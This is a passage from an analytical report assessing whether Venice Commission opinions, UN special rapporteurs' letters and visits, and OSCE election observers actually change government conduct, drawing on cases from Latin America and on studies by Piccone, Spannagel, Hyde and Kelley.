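The Commission mainly warned against "maximalist" texts, which fix many specific social and economic policies in the constitution, because it thought they were less likely to win broad agreement or to last. The Council, where right-wing parties had a large majority, still left such policies in its final text, including a property tax exemption for people's main homes. In December 2023 voters rejected this draft too, by about 56 to 44 percent. The left-leaning Convention had also received much the same advice about detail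 and had not taken it.

Chile made a more conventional third request in 2025, when its justice minister, Jaime Gajardo, asked about draft constitutional amendments on the judiciary, which included a new council to appoint judges. The government was responding to a scandal over influence-peddling in judicial appointments. A delegation visited in April, and the Venice Commission scheduled the opinion for its June session. This time the request came from a minister in the government that had proposed the text, and Congress could still amend it. Later versions of the bill are therefore better evidence of the Commission's influence than either referendum. But that government left office in March 2026, so any change after that date may reflect the new government's preferences.

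### Peru

Peru has made several requests to the Venice Commission on unrelated subjects. It asked for an opinion on anti-discrimination legislation in February 2015 and withdrew the request in July, according to the Commission's list of its work on the country. Because there was no opinion, this case is left out when calculating the share of opinions that states follow. If governments tend to withdraw requests when they expect criticism, the remaining opinions will make states look more receptive than they are.

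The next request came out of a conflict between Peru's president and Congress. In July 2019 President Martín Vizcarra proposed a constitutional amendment to bring elections forward. A Peruvian government can ask Congress for a vote of confidence, and if Congress refuses confidence to two cabinets, the president may dissolve it. Pedro Olaechea, the president of Congress, asked the Venice Commission whether a government could tie such a vote to a constitutional amendment. A delegation visited Lima on 23 and 24 September. On 30 September Vizcarra dissolved Congress after a confidence dispute over a different matter, the selection of Constitutional Tribunal judges. The Commission adopted its opinion in October, after the Congress that requested it had been dissolved.

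In 2021 a new Congress passed a law that stopped governments from seeking votes of confidence on constitutional amendments. Its members could have read the opinion by then, but they also had an obvious interest in making it harder for a president to dissolve Congress, so the timing alone doesn't show whether the opinion influenced them.

The opinion on article 99 was better timed, because the Venice Commission adopted it on 14 and 15 March 2025, while the amendment to that article was still a draft. Article 99 lists the officials whom Congress can impeach, and the amendment would have added the members of the bodies that run elections and settle electoral disputes. This would have given Congress power over the people who supervise its own elections.

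Later that year, Peru's judiciary used the procedure against reforms that affected it. Janet Tello, the head of the country's courts, wrote to the Commission on 5 September 2025, according to the Venice Commission (2026). The reforms covered the discipline and criminal liability of judges, the removal of Supreme Court judges, and the power of ordinary courts to set aside laws that conflict with the constitution or human rights treaties. The Commission's delegation did not reach Lima until February 2026. The Commission described the reforms as "adopted as well as pending", so to change some of them Congress would have had to amend laws it had already passed.

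### Mexico

Manuel González Oropeza, formerly Mexico's substitute member of the Commission, writes that its opinion on electoral legislation influenced the country's 2014 constitutional reform, but he doesn't say which provisions it changed (Gonzalez Oropeza, in *Rule of Law on the International Context*). The reform's best-known result was the National Electoral Institute (INE), which replaced a federal body and gained powers over state and local elections. The Commission adopted its opinion in June 2013 (Venice Commission, 2022), but Mexico's three main parties had already agreed to create a national electoral authority in a pact of December 2012. The opinion may have affected the details of the reform, but the plan for a national authority predated it.

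Two later reforms allow a better test, because the same governing party, Morena, tried twice to have voters elect judges. In 2022 President Andrés Manuel López Obrador proposed replacing the INE with a new body and having voters elect its members and the judges of the Electoral Tribunal. The INE's president, Lorenzo Córdova, requested an opinion on 28 June, and the Commission adopted it in October, before Congress had voted. The Venice Commission's *Opinion on the Draft Constitutional Amendments Concerning the Electoral System* concluded that the plan did not sufficiently protect the independence of these officials and that electing them was inconsistent with electoral standards. Milenio (2022) reported further criticism, including that the reform would disadvantage smaller political groups.

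According to Político MX (2022), the Chamber of Deputies rejected this advice on the grounds that Mexican legislators should judge the matter. The Chamber's president, Santiago Creel, a member of the opposition, said he appreciated the Commission's work but that no opinion was better than that of the people who had built Mexico's democratic institutions.

The amendment failed in the Chamber that December, an outcome in line with the Commission's opinion. The opinion gave opponents another argument, but nothing suggests that it changed the vote. Morena and its allies lacked the two-thirds majority they needed, the opposition parties refused to supply the missing votes, and large crowds had marched in November to defend the INE.

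Morena did much better in the elections of June 2024. On 15 September Mexico enacted a reform under which voters elect every judge, from local courts to the Supreme Court and the Electoral Tribunal (International IDEA's *Judicial reform ushers in new era of popularly elected judges* (2024)). The Chamber of Deputies dealt with the bill on 2 and 3 September, and the Senate and the state legislatures followed within days. Diritti Comparati's *Judicial reform in Mexico* describes a process that allowed no deliberation.

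López Obrador sent the reform to the Chamber in February 2024, about seven months before its enactment, so the Venice Commission would have had time to review it if someone had asked. The Commission's summary of its work in Latin America in 2024 and 2025 mentions a visit for Mexico's general election but no opinion on the judicial reform. Its closest advice was therefore the opinion of October 2022, which came almost two years before the reform was enacted and dealt only with how electoral officials and electoral judges are elected. The reform went against that advice on electoral judges.

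The Commission had given its advice before both votes, and Morena wanted elected judges both times. The main difference was the number of seats Morena controlled. This suggests that the advice had little effect on the outcome in 2022, although it may have helped some opposition deputies justify their position.

Mexicans first voted for judges on 1 June 2025, filling 881 federal posts, including all nine seats on the Supreme Court. Turnout was 13 percent, according to CIVICUS Lens' *Mexico’s judicial elections consolidate ruling party power*. Another amendment in 2026 postponed the next judicial elections to 2028 and adjusted some rules, but kept the popular vote. Vanguardia's *A vueltas con el Ornitorrinco Judicial* (2026), an opinion column, compares the system to a platypus and argues that judges should represent the law, not a community's political interests.

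### Presidential re-election and Bolivia

Bolivia is not a member of the Venice Commission, but a study by the Commission became part of a long dispute over the Bolivian presidency. The country's constitution allows a president only one consecutive re-election. In February 2016 voters rejected a proposal to relax the limit for President Evo Morales. His supporters then went to the Constitutional Tribunal, which set the limit aside in November 2017. The Tribunal relied on the American Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to stand for office and lists the grounds on which a state may restrict it. The list includes age and nationality but not term limits.

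While that case was pending, Luis Almagro, the secretary general of the Organization of American States (OAS), asked the Commission whether re-election is a human right. The Commission replied in March 2018 with a general report on presidential term limits, not an opinion on Bolivia. It found no separate human right to re-election. It reasoned that term limits restrict the right to stand, but have the legitimate purpose of stopping one person from using the advantages of office to stay in power. It also found that voters have no right to choose a candidate whom the constitution excludes.

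Bolivia's electoral authority accepted Morales's candidacy anyway that December. He ran in the October 2019 election and resigned the next month, after a disputed count and weeks of protest, and after the head of the armed forces called on him to step down.

By then Colombia had put much the same question to the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which interprets the American Convention. In Advisory Opinion 28, issued in June 2021, the Court found by five votes to two that the Convention protects no right to unlimited re-election and that allowing it is contrary to representative democracy. The Court cited the Commission's report, along with the constitutions of countries in the region and its own case law.

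In December 2023, Bolivia's Constitutional Tribunal relied on Advisory Opinion 28 to abandon its 2017 position and held that nobody may serve more than two presidential terms, consecutive or not. Morales was not on the ballot in 2025.

The citations link the Commission's argument to the Inter-American Court and then to the Bolivian judges, but they don't show that the Commission's report was necessary. The Court had its own principles to apply and could easily have reached the same answer without the report. In Bolivia, the judges who changed course had recently extended their own terms, and Morales had become a rival of President Luis Arce, whose supporters benefited from Morales's exclusion. The report's effect on the Bolivian ruling was at most indirect, and the ruling came more than five years after the report was published. A count of what Bolivia did in the first two or three years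 would have shown no influence.

The OAS has since made a similar request about Haiti, which has struggled to hold elections because of gang violence. Almagro asked the Commission how the country could organise them, and it adopted its final opinion in December 2024. In May 2025 the president of Haiti's electoral council asked the Commission directly about a draft decree on a referendum. The OAS's request may have introduced the Commission to officials who later wanted its help, though Haiti's authorities had their own reasons to seek it.

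### How much does the absence of EU rewards explain?

Four of these opinions, on Chile in 2022 and 2023, Peru in 2019 and Mexico in 2022, have outcomes clear enough to judge. None had a clear causal effect on the text or decision it addressed. But four cases is a very small sample. If p is the share of such opinions that have a clear effect, the probability of finding none in four independent cases is (1 − p)⁴, which stays above 5 percent until p reaches about 0.53. So four cases without a clear effect would not be very surprising even if half of all opinions in the region had one.

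The four cases also differ from many European ones because the institutions that requested the opinions could not decide the outcome. Chile's Senate asked about texts that other bodies were writing, Peru's Congress about a power that the president might use against it, and Mexico's electoral institute about a bill to replace it. The evaluators' table for 2018 to 2020 would count all of these as requests by states. The Polish Senate was in the same position in 2020 and also failed, even though Poland is in the EU. The weak results in Latin America may therefore owe as much to the requesters' lack of power as to the absence of EU rewards.

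Latin American governments also faced outside pressure. In August 2024 the US ambassador to Mexico publicly called the election of judges a risk to democracy, and López Obrador responded by pausing relations with the embassy. The criticism came with no offer of a specific benefit, and it did not stop the reform. An EU-style offer might not have worked either, since Hungary's government resisted the Venice Commission for years while receiving EU money.

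In these cases, without a reward or a court order to back it, the Commission's advice did not stop majorities that had the votes and wanted to proceed. The cases provide much less evidence about governments that are undecided, or that ask for help with their own bills. Chile's 2025 request is the only one of that kind here. Comparing it with similar requests from countries seeking EU membership would be more useful than adding more cases like Mexico's.

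## Do governments act on what UN special rapporteurs tell them?

In Mexico and Peru, the institutions that asked the Venice Commission for advice could not decide what happened next. UN special rapporteurs don't need a request, and they write directly to the government they hold responsible. But they have no money or membership to offer, and most of their letters accuse the recipient of something. Because they send hundreds of letters a year, researchers have far more cases to count than with constitutional opinions. However, researchers have mostly counted replies, and a government can reply without changing anything.

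### Nearly 9,000 letters

In *Catalysts for Rights*, a Brookings Institution report, Piccone (2010) examined 8,713 letters that 17 thematic mandates sent between 2004 and 2008. Almost all went to one of 174 governments. His team read the replies, which UN staff had summarised in public reports, and put each letter into one category.

| What the reply showed | Share of all letters |
|---|---|
| The government did not reply | 50.7% |
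| It replied but did not address the allegation | 7.8% |
| It denied the allegation without showing that anyone had properly investigated | 21.0% |
| It answered part of the allegation, or had begun an investigation | 14.8% |
| It had completed an adequate investigation or taken concrete steps | 3.5% |
| The reply was still awaiting translation | 2.2% |

Piccone's figure for positive responses, 18.3 percent, is the sum of the 14.8 and 3.5 percent. It is a share of all letters, and would be about 37 percent of the letters that received a reply. Most of the positive replies were incomplete, so the figure is a generous measure of action. *Human Rights Special Procedures*, a later report (Limon and Piccone 2014), used a stricter measure. It found that governments answered about half of the letters and that 8 percent of the answers reflected substantive steps, or about 4 percent of all letters.

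Even the strict figure of 3.5 percent does not measure changed outcomes. A case could count toward it if the government investigated properly and found no violation, and the coders had only the government's own account to go on. The figure can also miss real changes, because a government that quietly freed a prisoner and never wrote back would count as not having replied. The team counted a joint letter once for each rapporteur who recorded it, so one well-answered letter could add several successes to the total.

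Democracies gave a positive response to 28 percent of letters and other states to 11 percent. Democracies left 47 percent of letters unanswered, compared with 53 percent for other states. The share of letters that received a positive response was 7 percent in Africa, 13 percent in Asia and about 34 percent in Latin America, Eastern Europe and the West. Some of these differences may reflect which cases the letters raised, since a letter about one police assault is easier to answer well than a letter about torture throughout a prison system.

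The UN's statistics count replies and substantive replies, but not outcomes. For 2024, the UN Human Rights Council's *Activities of special rapporteurs, independent experts and working groups* (2025) lists 665 letters and 349 replies, 308 of them substantive. The UN puts the rate of substantive replies at just under 47 percent. A reasoned denial can presumably count as substantive, so the closest figure in Piccone's data is the 39 percent of letters that received a reply addressing the allegation, even if only to reject it. Governments may have become slightly more willing to answer since the period Piccone studied, but the definitions differ too much to be sure.

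One case that Piccone counts as a success shows how hard it is to tell from a government's reply whether a rapporteur's letter caused it to act. In November 2004 the UN's expert on human rights defenders wrote to Bahrain about two activists whom the authorities had arrested, along with about a dozen others, at a peaceful protest. Bahrain replied that, three weeks after it received the letter, the king had ordered the release of everyone arrested in the incident. The timing is consistent with the letter having had an effect, but the order covered the whole group, so the king may have been responding to the protest itself or to pressure at home. Piccone says his project did not try to establish causation, which he considered virtually impossible.

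### What happened to the people named in the letters

Janika Spannagel, a researcher who worked at the Global Public Policy Institute (GPPi) in Berlin, came closer to measuring outcomes. She studied letters about human rights defenders, people such as activists, lawyers and journalists who work peacefully for the rights of others.

Her first study, GPPi's *Chasing Shadows* (2018), analysed every letter the defenders mandate had sent since it began in 2000. The rapporteur could take up only about 550 individual cases a year, a fraction of those submitted. The criteria for choosing among eligible cases were largely undefined, and the UN did not systematically register the cases it received.

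Spannagel later described the result of these choices in *Rethinking campaigns on human rights defenders*, published by OpenGlobalRights. Among more than 12,000 cases from 2000 to 2016, almost three quarters involved a threat to someone's physical safety or liberty, and 56 percent involved detention. Just 4 percent involved only milder measures, such as travel bans, dismissals or surveillance. The letters are therefore a poor guide to how governments usually obstruct activists, and a success rate calculated from them applies mainly to severe cases.

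Her second study, GPPi's *Do UN Communications Make a Difference for Human Rights Defenders?*, covered cases from 2004 to 2015. She took a random sample and asked advocates involved in each case what had happened and whether the UN's attention had helped. She concluded from their answers that the UN's letters very often had a protective effect. But many of the defenders were no better off a year later, even where she could identify some benefit from the UN's attention. Where things did improve, it was mostly because the authorities had eased the harsher forms of repression.

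Her claim that the letters helped depends on the advocates' judgement. They knew the cases well, but they had to guess what the government would have done without a letter, as the Venice Commission's members did when the evaluators surveyed them. Some had asked for the UN's help and may have wanted to believe that it worked. Comparing each defender's situation before and after the letter would be no better, because people usually write to the UN when things are at their worst, and some prisoners would have been released soon anyway.

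Spannagel also ran a regression on almost 500 cases to see which circumstances were associated with improvement. Cases involving businesses did not improve substantially. A country's dependence on aid and an upcoming review of its record by other UN members also helped predict outcomes, in ways that varied with the type of regime. The rapporteur had written about all of these cases, so the regression can show when improvement was more likely to follow a letter, but not whether the letter caused it.

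A more convincing test would compare these defenders with similar people whose cases the rapporteur received but did not take up. If the rapporteur left those cases out for lack of time, the two groups might be nearly alike. Nobody can draw that sample from the UN's records, because the UN did not keep a proper register of incoming cases.

A third dataset covers people who suffered reprisals for cooperating with the UN. Spannagel (2021), in *UN Action on Reprisals*, coded 709 entries from the Secretary-General's annual reports, sent questionnaires about 100 randomly chosen cases, and got 68 back. Most respondents were the victims themselves. They reported that the situation had improved in 24 percent of cases, both soon after the UN acted and in the longer term, and had worsened in 29 percent in the longer term. The UN's own follow-up reports recorded positive developments in only 4 percent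 of the same cases. Official records can evidently understate good outcomes, perhaps because people who are safe again have less reason to contact the UN.

The studies found different outcomes when the UN raised a case repeatedly. Victims of reprisals were more likely to benefit when several parts of the UN kept raising their case, whereas defenders who were the subject of repeated letters rarely saw their situation improve. GPPi notes that a further letter about a defender nearly always concerned a new violation. Those defenders were in growing trouble, so their poor results don't show that repeating a demand is useless.

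### Why visits seem to work better

Piccone concluded that letters were generally ineffective and that country visits were the rapporteurs' most influential tool. His evidence on visits comes from interviews that he and his team held with more than 230 people and groups, and from his trips to Spain, Morocco, the United Kingdom, Indonesia and Colombia. He gathered many examples of action after a visit but did not calculate what share of recommendations governments carried out, so he has no figures for visits to compare with his figures for letters.

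Some of the examples are persuasive. In 2004 the UN's independent expert on Afghanistan found that the authorities had illegally held 734 Afghans and Pakistanis in a Kabul prison for more than 30 months. He raised the case with the justice minister in May, and President Hamid Karzai released 534 of the prisoners. The expert's influence is easier to believe here than in a broad legal reform, because the request concerned a specific group of prisoners and the government could grant it at once. Afghanistan's government also depended heavily on foreign support at the time.

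In Spain, a rapporteur's influence took years to appear, so a count of government responses in 2004 would have recorded a rejection. After a visit in 2003, the rapporteur on torture recommended video cameras in interrogation rooms. The government replied with 80 pages that disputed nearly every recommendation in his report and explained why cameras were not feasible. By 2008 it had ordered cameras installed in the detention areas of police stations.

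Seven conditions came up repeatedly in Piccone's research:

- The UN had credibility in the country.
- The visit came at a good moment, typically when a country was moving away from war or authoritarian rule.
- The expert had prepared well and made specific recommendations. One senior official said that a report which left out the government's side went into the trash.
- Someone in the government or parliament was willing to take the matter up.
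- Local organisations could brief the expert and campaign afterwards.
- Journalists were free to cover the visit.
- UN staff in the country helped to prepare it and follow it up.

Campaigning after a rapporteur made recommendations may have mattered most. Piccone found that in many cases a persistent organisation was the main reason a government acted at all. In Northern Ireland, a coalition led by British Irish Rights Watch pressed for the recommendations of the rapporteur on judges and lawyers for six years, until the authorities had implemented all but one. The peace process was reshaping Northern Ireland's institutions at the same time, so the rapporteur and the campaigners can't take all the credit.

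Piccone drew these conditions largely from visits that people remembered as useful, so it is hard to know how many unsuccessful visits also met them. Governments must also consent to a visit, and those that do are probably more willing to listen. Piccone pointed out that closed states such as Zimbabwe and Eritrea could avoid scrutiny by refusing visits, while states that allowed them received more criticism.

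### Agreeing without changing

A government may also consent to a visit to look cooperative. Researchers on indigenous rights use the term ritualism for when a government makes the expected gestures, such as hosting the expert, welcoming the report and endorsing the principles, but changes little of what the experts criticised. The legal scholar Fleur Adcock applied the idea to New Zealand, which successive rapporteurs on indigenous peoples visited in 2005 and 2010.

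A dispute over New Zealand's coastline shows why ritualism is hard to detect by counting implemented recommendations. A 2004 law stopped Māori from asking the courts to recognise customary ownership of the foreshore and seabed. The rapporteur recommended repealing or amending it, and the government dismissed his report. In 2011 a later government, which relied on the Māori Party's support, repealed the law and reopened the courts to these claims. But claimants now had to show that they had used and occupied an area exclusively since 1840, a test many Māori considered unfair. A researcher would still mark the recommendation as implemented, and would do the same for the Hungarian laws that followed the Venice Commission's wording but not its purpose.

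Ritualism can be hard to distinguish from slow reform, and campaigners can sometimes use a government's public promises to put pressure on it. But the figures on standing invitations suggest that governments can easily promise access to rapporteurs without providing much of it. The number of member states that had issued an invitation rose from 72 in 2010 to 128 by the end of 2024. Yet rapporteurs made 73 visits in 2009 and 57 in 2024, even though the number of mandates had grown by half. Lack of money and time also limits visits, but some invitations have led to very little access. Iran had issued one by 2010, when it had not admitted a rapporteur for five years and had seven requests pending.

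### When governments stop cooperating

A state that no longer wants to reply to rapporteurs can stop. In 2018, the year it left the Human Rights Council, the United States reportedly stopped answering rapporteurs' letters after early May, leaving at least 13 letters unanswered. It broke no binding obligation and faced no legal penalty.

The pattern has since returned. *Human Rights Council members among least cooperative with UN experts*, an analysis by the Geneva-based International Service for Human Rights, found that the United States and Israel received the most letters in 2025 and gave no substantive reply to any. Council members Pakistan, Thailand and India gave little or no substantive response. As of March 2026, China had 21 visit requests awaiting confirmation. Pakistan had 12 and had not hosted a rapporteur since 2012. States promise to cooperate when they stand for election to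 the Council, but nine of the 13 states with ten or more pending or declined visit requests were members.

Other governments have tried to leave the system or shut part of it down. On 27 February 2025 Nicaragua announced that it was disengaging from the Council and its subsidiary mechanisms, according to Universal Rights Group's *Report on the 58th session of the Human Rights Council*. In July the Council considered a draft resolution from Eritrea (UN Geneva, 2025) to end the mandate of the rapporteur scrutinising Eritrea's own record, and voted it down.

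Some governments have retaliated against the experts themselves. That same month the United States imposed sanctions on Francesca Albanese, the rapporteur on the occupied Palestinian territories, citing her support for the International Criminal Court's efforts to prosecute Americans and Israelis. The sanctions froze any assets she had in the United States and barred Americans from doing business with her. CIVICUS's *Independent Special Procedures under attack amid reprisals, sanctions, and de-funding* warns that such acts severely hinder independent monitoring. Rapporteurs have some legal protection. In 1999 the International Court of Justice found that Param Cumaraswamy, a rapporteur sued for defamation in Malaysia, was immune from legal process for what he said in his official role. But that ruling concerned lawsuits, and it did not stop the United States from imposing sanctions.

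The people who talk to rapporteurs take greater risks. In 2009 gunmen in Nairobi killed Oscar Kingara and John Paul Oulu, two Kenyan activists who had met the rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. Spannagel found that the Secretary-General's reports had not mentioned the case since 2012, although the authorities had never properly investigated it. Fear of reprisals can also distort the statistics on letters, because a government that frightens people out of contacting the UN will receive fewer letters.

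Lack of money has become a further obstacle. In OHCHR's *HC Letter on mandated activities* (2025), the UN's human rights chief told the Council that a cash shortage was significantly affecting the rapporteurs' work, including their visits. ISHR reports that each mandate can now make one visit a year, down from two. Reports to the Council fell from 133 in 2024 to 118 in 2025, according to ISHR's *Letter to UN Member States on Special Procedures reporting* (2026). That is the lowest number since at least 2014, apart from 2021 and 2022, when there were 89. If Piccone was right that visits are the rapporteurs' most effective tool, the cuts have limited the tool that works best. They do not explain why some states leave letters and visit requests unanswered, since a government can agree to a visit and settle the date later.

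### What reply rates leave out

Supporters of the rapporteurs argue that reply rates measure only part of the work. Even without a reply, they say, a letter puts a complaint on record, shows officials that outsiders are watching and may prevent something worse. The rapporteur on defenders told the UN Human Rights Council in a report that defenders see letters as one of the main forms of international protection available to them. A rapporteur has an interest in saying so, but Spannagel's survey gives the claim some independent support. In a later book chapter, Spannagel concluded that letters were likely to protect defenders overall, but that the effect depended on the case and was limited when businesses were involved in the original attack.

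Spannagel warns that a government may present an activist's release as a concession, then use quieter methods, such as a travel ban or surveillance, to stop that person's work. Release is still a great benefit to someone in prison, but it doesn't show that the government has become more tolerant of criticism.

Rapporteurs also develop standards that others use. The UN's expert on internally displaced people, those who have fled their homes but not their country, promoted guiding principles for their treatment. After UN expert visits to Turkey in 2002 and 2005, the government commissioned a study of how many people were displaced, trained local governors in the principles and began to address compensation for lost property. Piccone counts this as a success. But Turkey was also seeking EU membership and facing cases over the displacement at the European Court of Human Rights, so the expert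 may have had more influence on the form of its response than on its decision to respond.

In 2024 rapporteurs submitted legal arguments to the supreme courts of India and the United States, among others. Such work could influence a government through its own judges, as the Venice Commission's report on term limits may have done in Bolivia. The rate at which governments reply to rapporteurs doesn't include this work, or that of the UN's group of experts on arbitrary detention, which learned in 2024 that at least 50 people covered by its opinions had been released. Nobody knows how many of them would have been freed without an opinion.

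Piccone and Spannagel studied letters about alleged violations, but neither reported separate results for letters about bills and existing laws, which most resemble Venice Commission opinions. The UN publishes those letters after 48 hours, so a researcher could compare them with the laws that parliaments eventually passed.

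## Does OSCE election observation change how elections are run?

Unlike UN rapporteurs, who usually write about events they did not witness, ODIHR's observers are in the polling station while people vote. Their presence may discourage cheating on the day, and their recommendations may persuade the state to change its rules before the next election. Researchers have tested the first effect with experiments. The evidence on the second consists mainly of counts of implemented recommendations, which have the same weaknesses as the counts for the Venice Commission.

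### A natural experiment in Armenia

When President Robert Kocharian ran for re-election in Armenia on 19 February 2003, observers and journalists saw people stuffing ballot boxes, buying votes and intimidating party witnesses, mostly for the president's benefit. Susan Hyde (2011), in *The Observer Effect in International Politics*, compared polling stations within this election to test whether ODIHR's observers had reduced the fraud. Comparing observed elections with unobserved ones would not have settled the question, because governments may invite observers more readily when they expect a close or clean vote.

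The OSCE had 233 observers in the country for the first round. The mission's staff gave each team its own set of polling stations from the full list, aiming to cover the whole country, including rural areas, without overlap. They had no data on how a given neighbourhood was likely to vote, and they discouraged teams from visiting other stations that seemed convenient or suspicious. Nobody announced the routes in advance. Hyde argued that this came close to choosing the stations by lot, although no one had actually drawn lots. Researchers call it a natural experiment when circumstances outside their control divide similar places into groups almost at random.

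If the visited and unvisited stations were alike before the observers came, any difference in Kocharian's average vote share must come from the observers or from chance. Armenia's election commission published the results for every station, so Hyde could compare 1,764 of them. In the first round, Kocharian averaged 54.2 percent at stations without observers and 48.3 percent at stations with them. That 5.9-point gap has a standard error of 1 point, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

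The observers may have caused a runoff. They visited about 42 percent of the polling stations. If they lowered Kocharian's share by 5.9 points there and had no effect elsewhere, they cut his national result by about 2.5 points (0.42 × 5.9). His official result was 49.48 percent, about half a point short of an outright win, so a drop of that size would have been enough to cause the runoff. He won it on 5 March.

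The main doubt is whether observers were assigned to polling stations randomly enough. They reached 70 percent of the stations in the capital, Yerevan, but only 26 percent in the region of Shirak. If Kocharian was simply less popular in the capital, his share would be lower at the visited stations even if the observers deterred nobody. Hyde's result answers much of this objection, because the gap was still 5.5 points after she controlled for whether a station was urban and whether it was near Nagorno-Karabakh, the disputed region that Kocharian came from.

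The runoff results are harder to interpret. Kocharian did 2 points worse at the stations observers visited on the day of the runoff, and 4 points worse at those they had visited in the first round, whether or not they came back. These figures overlap because many stations had visits in both rounds. If the two effects add up, a visit on the day of the runoff lowered his result by about 1 point, and a visit two weeks earlier lowered it by nearly 4. Hyde argues that officials who had met observers once expected them again and cheated less. But the same pattern would appear if the stations visited in the first round were already less favourable to Kocharian. Hyde tested whether visits in the runoff were related to first-round results and found no significant link, but the margin of error was wide enough to hide a difference of several points. The test also covered only the choice of stations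 for the runoff, not for the first round.

She removed this doubt in her next test, at Indonesia's 2004 presidential runoff, where the Carter Center, an American organisation that observes elections, let her assign its observers by lottery. Few people expected fraud, and the observers' visits raised the vote for the incumbent, Megawati Sukarnoputri, who lost and handed over power peacefully. Hyde thinks that officials followed the rules more carefully when foreigners were watching. Together the two elections are good evidence that observers change what happens at the polling stations they visit. They are weaker evidence of how much fraud observers prevent across a whole country, because party workers can cheat somewhere else instead.

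### Cheating that moves or changes form

Displacement of this kind can distort a comparison like Hyde's. Suppose party workers plan 100 fake votes at each of two stations. When observers arrive at the first, the workers move 50 of its fake votes to the second. The stations now have 50 and 150 fake votes, which looks like deterrence even though the total is still 200.

*Deterring or Displacing Electoral Irregularities?* (Ichino and Schündeln, 2012) reports a 2008 experiment in Ghana designed to measure displacement directly. The experiment focused on voter registration because a party that wants to add fake votes on election day first needs extra names on the register. Ghana's election commission had expected 800,000 new voters that year and registered nearly 2 million. Some were people who had lost their cards and registered again by mistake, but the two main parties also accused each other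 of bringing in supporters to register illegally.

The researchers worked with a coalition of Ghanaian observer groups. They sorted constituencies into sets of three with similar past results and randomly picked one from each set to receive observers, which gave them 13 constituencies with observers and 26 without. Within those 13, they randomly picked about a quarter of the local registration areas for visits, so they could compare areas with observers, nearby areas and areas farther away.

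Where Ichino and Schündeln assigned observers, registration rose by 3.5 percentage points less than it otherwise would have. But in unobserved areas, registration rose by about 2.7 points more for each observed area within five kilometres, apparently because party agents had driven some of their recruits to the next registration centre. Registration also rose by about 4 points less in parts of the same constituencies far from any observer, perhaps because news of the observers had spread, though that estimate is less certain. When Ichino and Schündeln left the distance to other observers out of their analysis, they could detect no effect, which suggests that displacement had cancelled much of the deterrence.

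Ghana's registration period lasted 13 days, so party agents had time to adjust. ODIHR's teams arrive unannounced and usually move on within an hour or so, which makes it harder to shift fraud on election day, though well-organised parties can still do it. *Electoral fraud or violence*, an article on a separate experiment at Ghana's 2012 election, reports that observers reduced both fraud and violence at the stations they watched. Where one party dominated, its networks moved the fraud to unwatched stations. In competitive areas, party activists moved the violence instead, because moving violence takes less local organisation.

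Governments can also switch to methods that observers are less likely to see or condemn. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Obsolete Observers?*, Alberto Simpser and Daniela Donno found that high-quality monitoring was associated with later declines in the rule of law, public administration and media freedom. Their explanation is that rulers who can no longer safely stuff ballot boxes start to pressure courts, officials and journalists well before the vote. One of their examples is Armenia after 2003.

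The evidence for this serious charge is weaker than the evidence from the experiments. Nobody assigned observers to countries at random, and governments that are already tightening their control may be more likely to attract serious observers. Simpser and Donno don't recommend ending observation. The Wilson Quarterly (2012) reports that they think it still does good in countries that are new to it, and that without observers some rulers would go back to ballot stuffing.

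Ursula Daxecker found a similar shift in the timing of violence at African elections. According to a summary by GSDRC, a research service for aid agencies, violence before the election increased relative to violence on election day where international monitors were present. The shift was smaller when missions paid more attention to the weeks before the vote, but only for violence by non-state groups. ODIHR's full missions arrive six weeks before the vote, which is early enough to see one-sided television coverage but too late to stop a government that took over the broadcasters years before.

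### The cross-country record

Judith Kelley collected data on 1,324 national elections between 1975 and 2004, about a third of them monitored, and summarised the results in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2012). She rated an organisation as high quality if it criticised highly problematic elections at least half the time, a cut-off she admitted was arbitrary. The OSCE met this standard. She left out established democracies, single-party states and a few special cases, such as the first election after a war.

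| Observers present | Elections that changed who governed | Elections of acceptable quality |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality | 35% | 61% |
| Low-quality | 15% | 49% |
| None | 12% | 48% |

On these figures, lenient observers make almost no difference. Elections with strict observers look much better, but the observers may not be the reason. A government that expects to run a decent election has less to fear from OSCE observers, so it may be more willing to invite them. Kelley also found that monitoring worked best in countries already moving towards democracy, where citizens wanted reform and other states were willing to apply pressure. These are the countries most likely to improve without observers. Monitoring did little where leaders did not intend to give up power, where politics was violent, or where the winner took everything.

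Her data also show that much cheating continues when observers are present. The strictest organisation present found moderate or severe problems in over half of the monitored elections, and judged more than a fifth unacceptable. The Armenian election belongs with these. The 6-point reduction at visited stations was large, but it did not make the election fair.

### Observers who praise bad elections

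Criticism from strict observers helped set off mass protests in Georgia in 2003 and Ukraine in 2004, and in both countries the candidate or party that had claimed victory lost power. Rulers who saw this had a reason to want more lenient observers.

Critics call groups "zombie" monitors when they present themselves as real observers but praise elections that others condemn. Bush, Cottiero and Prather (2024), in *Zombies Ahead*, report that the number of organisations doing high-quality monitoring has levelled off while the number of low-quality ones has kept growing. They argue that a country is much more likely to host low-quality monitors if it has close ties to autocratic powers that promote them, or belongs to a regional organisation run by authoritarian governments. In ODIHR's own region, missions from the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, have regularly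 approved elections that ODIHR criticised.

A government that invites both strict and lenient observers can quote whichever it likes. After Zimbabwe's 2002 presidential election, Commonwealth observers were highly critical, those from the West African bloc ECOWAS praised the election, and a southern African mission was somewhere in between. Kelley found many cases in which observers were too lenient but none in which they invented fraud, so she advises readers to trust the harshest verdict, though voters who hear only state television may never learn of it.

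Observers who don't favor a regime sometimes judge its elections leniently too. The OSCE itself supervised Bosnia and Herzegovina's first postwar election, in 1996, and Kelley cites it as a case where observers had invested too much in an election to judge it freely.

### What happened to 3,814 recommendations

ODIHR issued 3,814 recommendations between 2013 and 2023, according to *Promoting free and fair elections in times of democratic decline* (Gomez, Mondon and Grospic, 2026). Two outside experts and a staff member of the OSCE's internal oversight office wrote this evaluation for the office. About 61 percent of the recommendations called for changes in law, 28 percent for changes in practice, and 10 percent for changes in lower-level rules, such as an election commission's regulations.

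The evaluators give conflicting figures for the number of missions behind these recommendations. In one chapter they count 253 observation activities over the period. In another they count 205, of which 153 were full missions and the rest were smaller formats, such as a visit by a handful of experts. They do not explain the difference between the two totals. The average activity produced about 15 recommendations using the higher total, or about 19 using the lower one. If only full missions made recommendations, as one passage implies, the average was 25. The uncertainty does not affect uptake rates, which are shares of recommendations.

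Gomez and colleagues have good reasons for not calculating an uptake rate for the whole region. ODIHR began systematically grading its past recommendations as fully, mostly, partially or not implemented only in April 2018, and it grades them only when it next observes an election in the same country. If a state changes its law the year after an election, the change may not be recorded for several years. ODIHR also repeats recommendations that states have ignored. If a state implements a recommendation only after ODIHR has made it in four reports, the records may show three failures and one success for that one reform.

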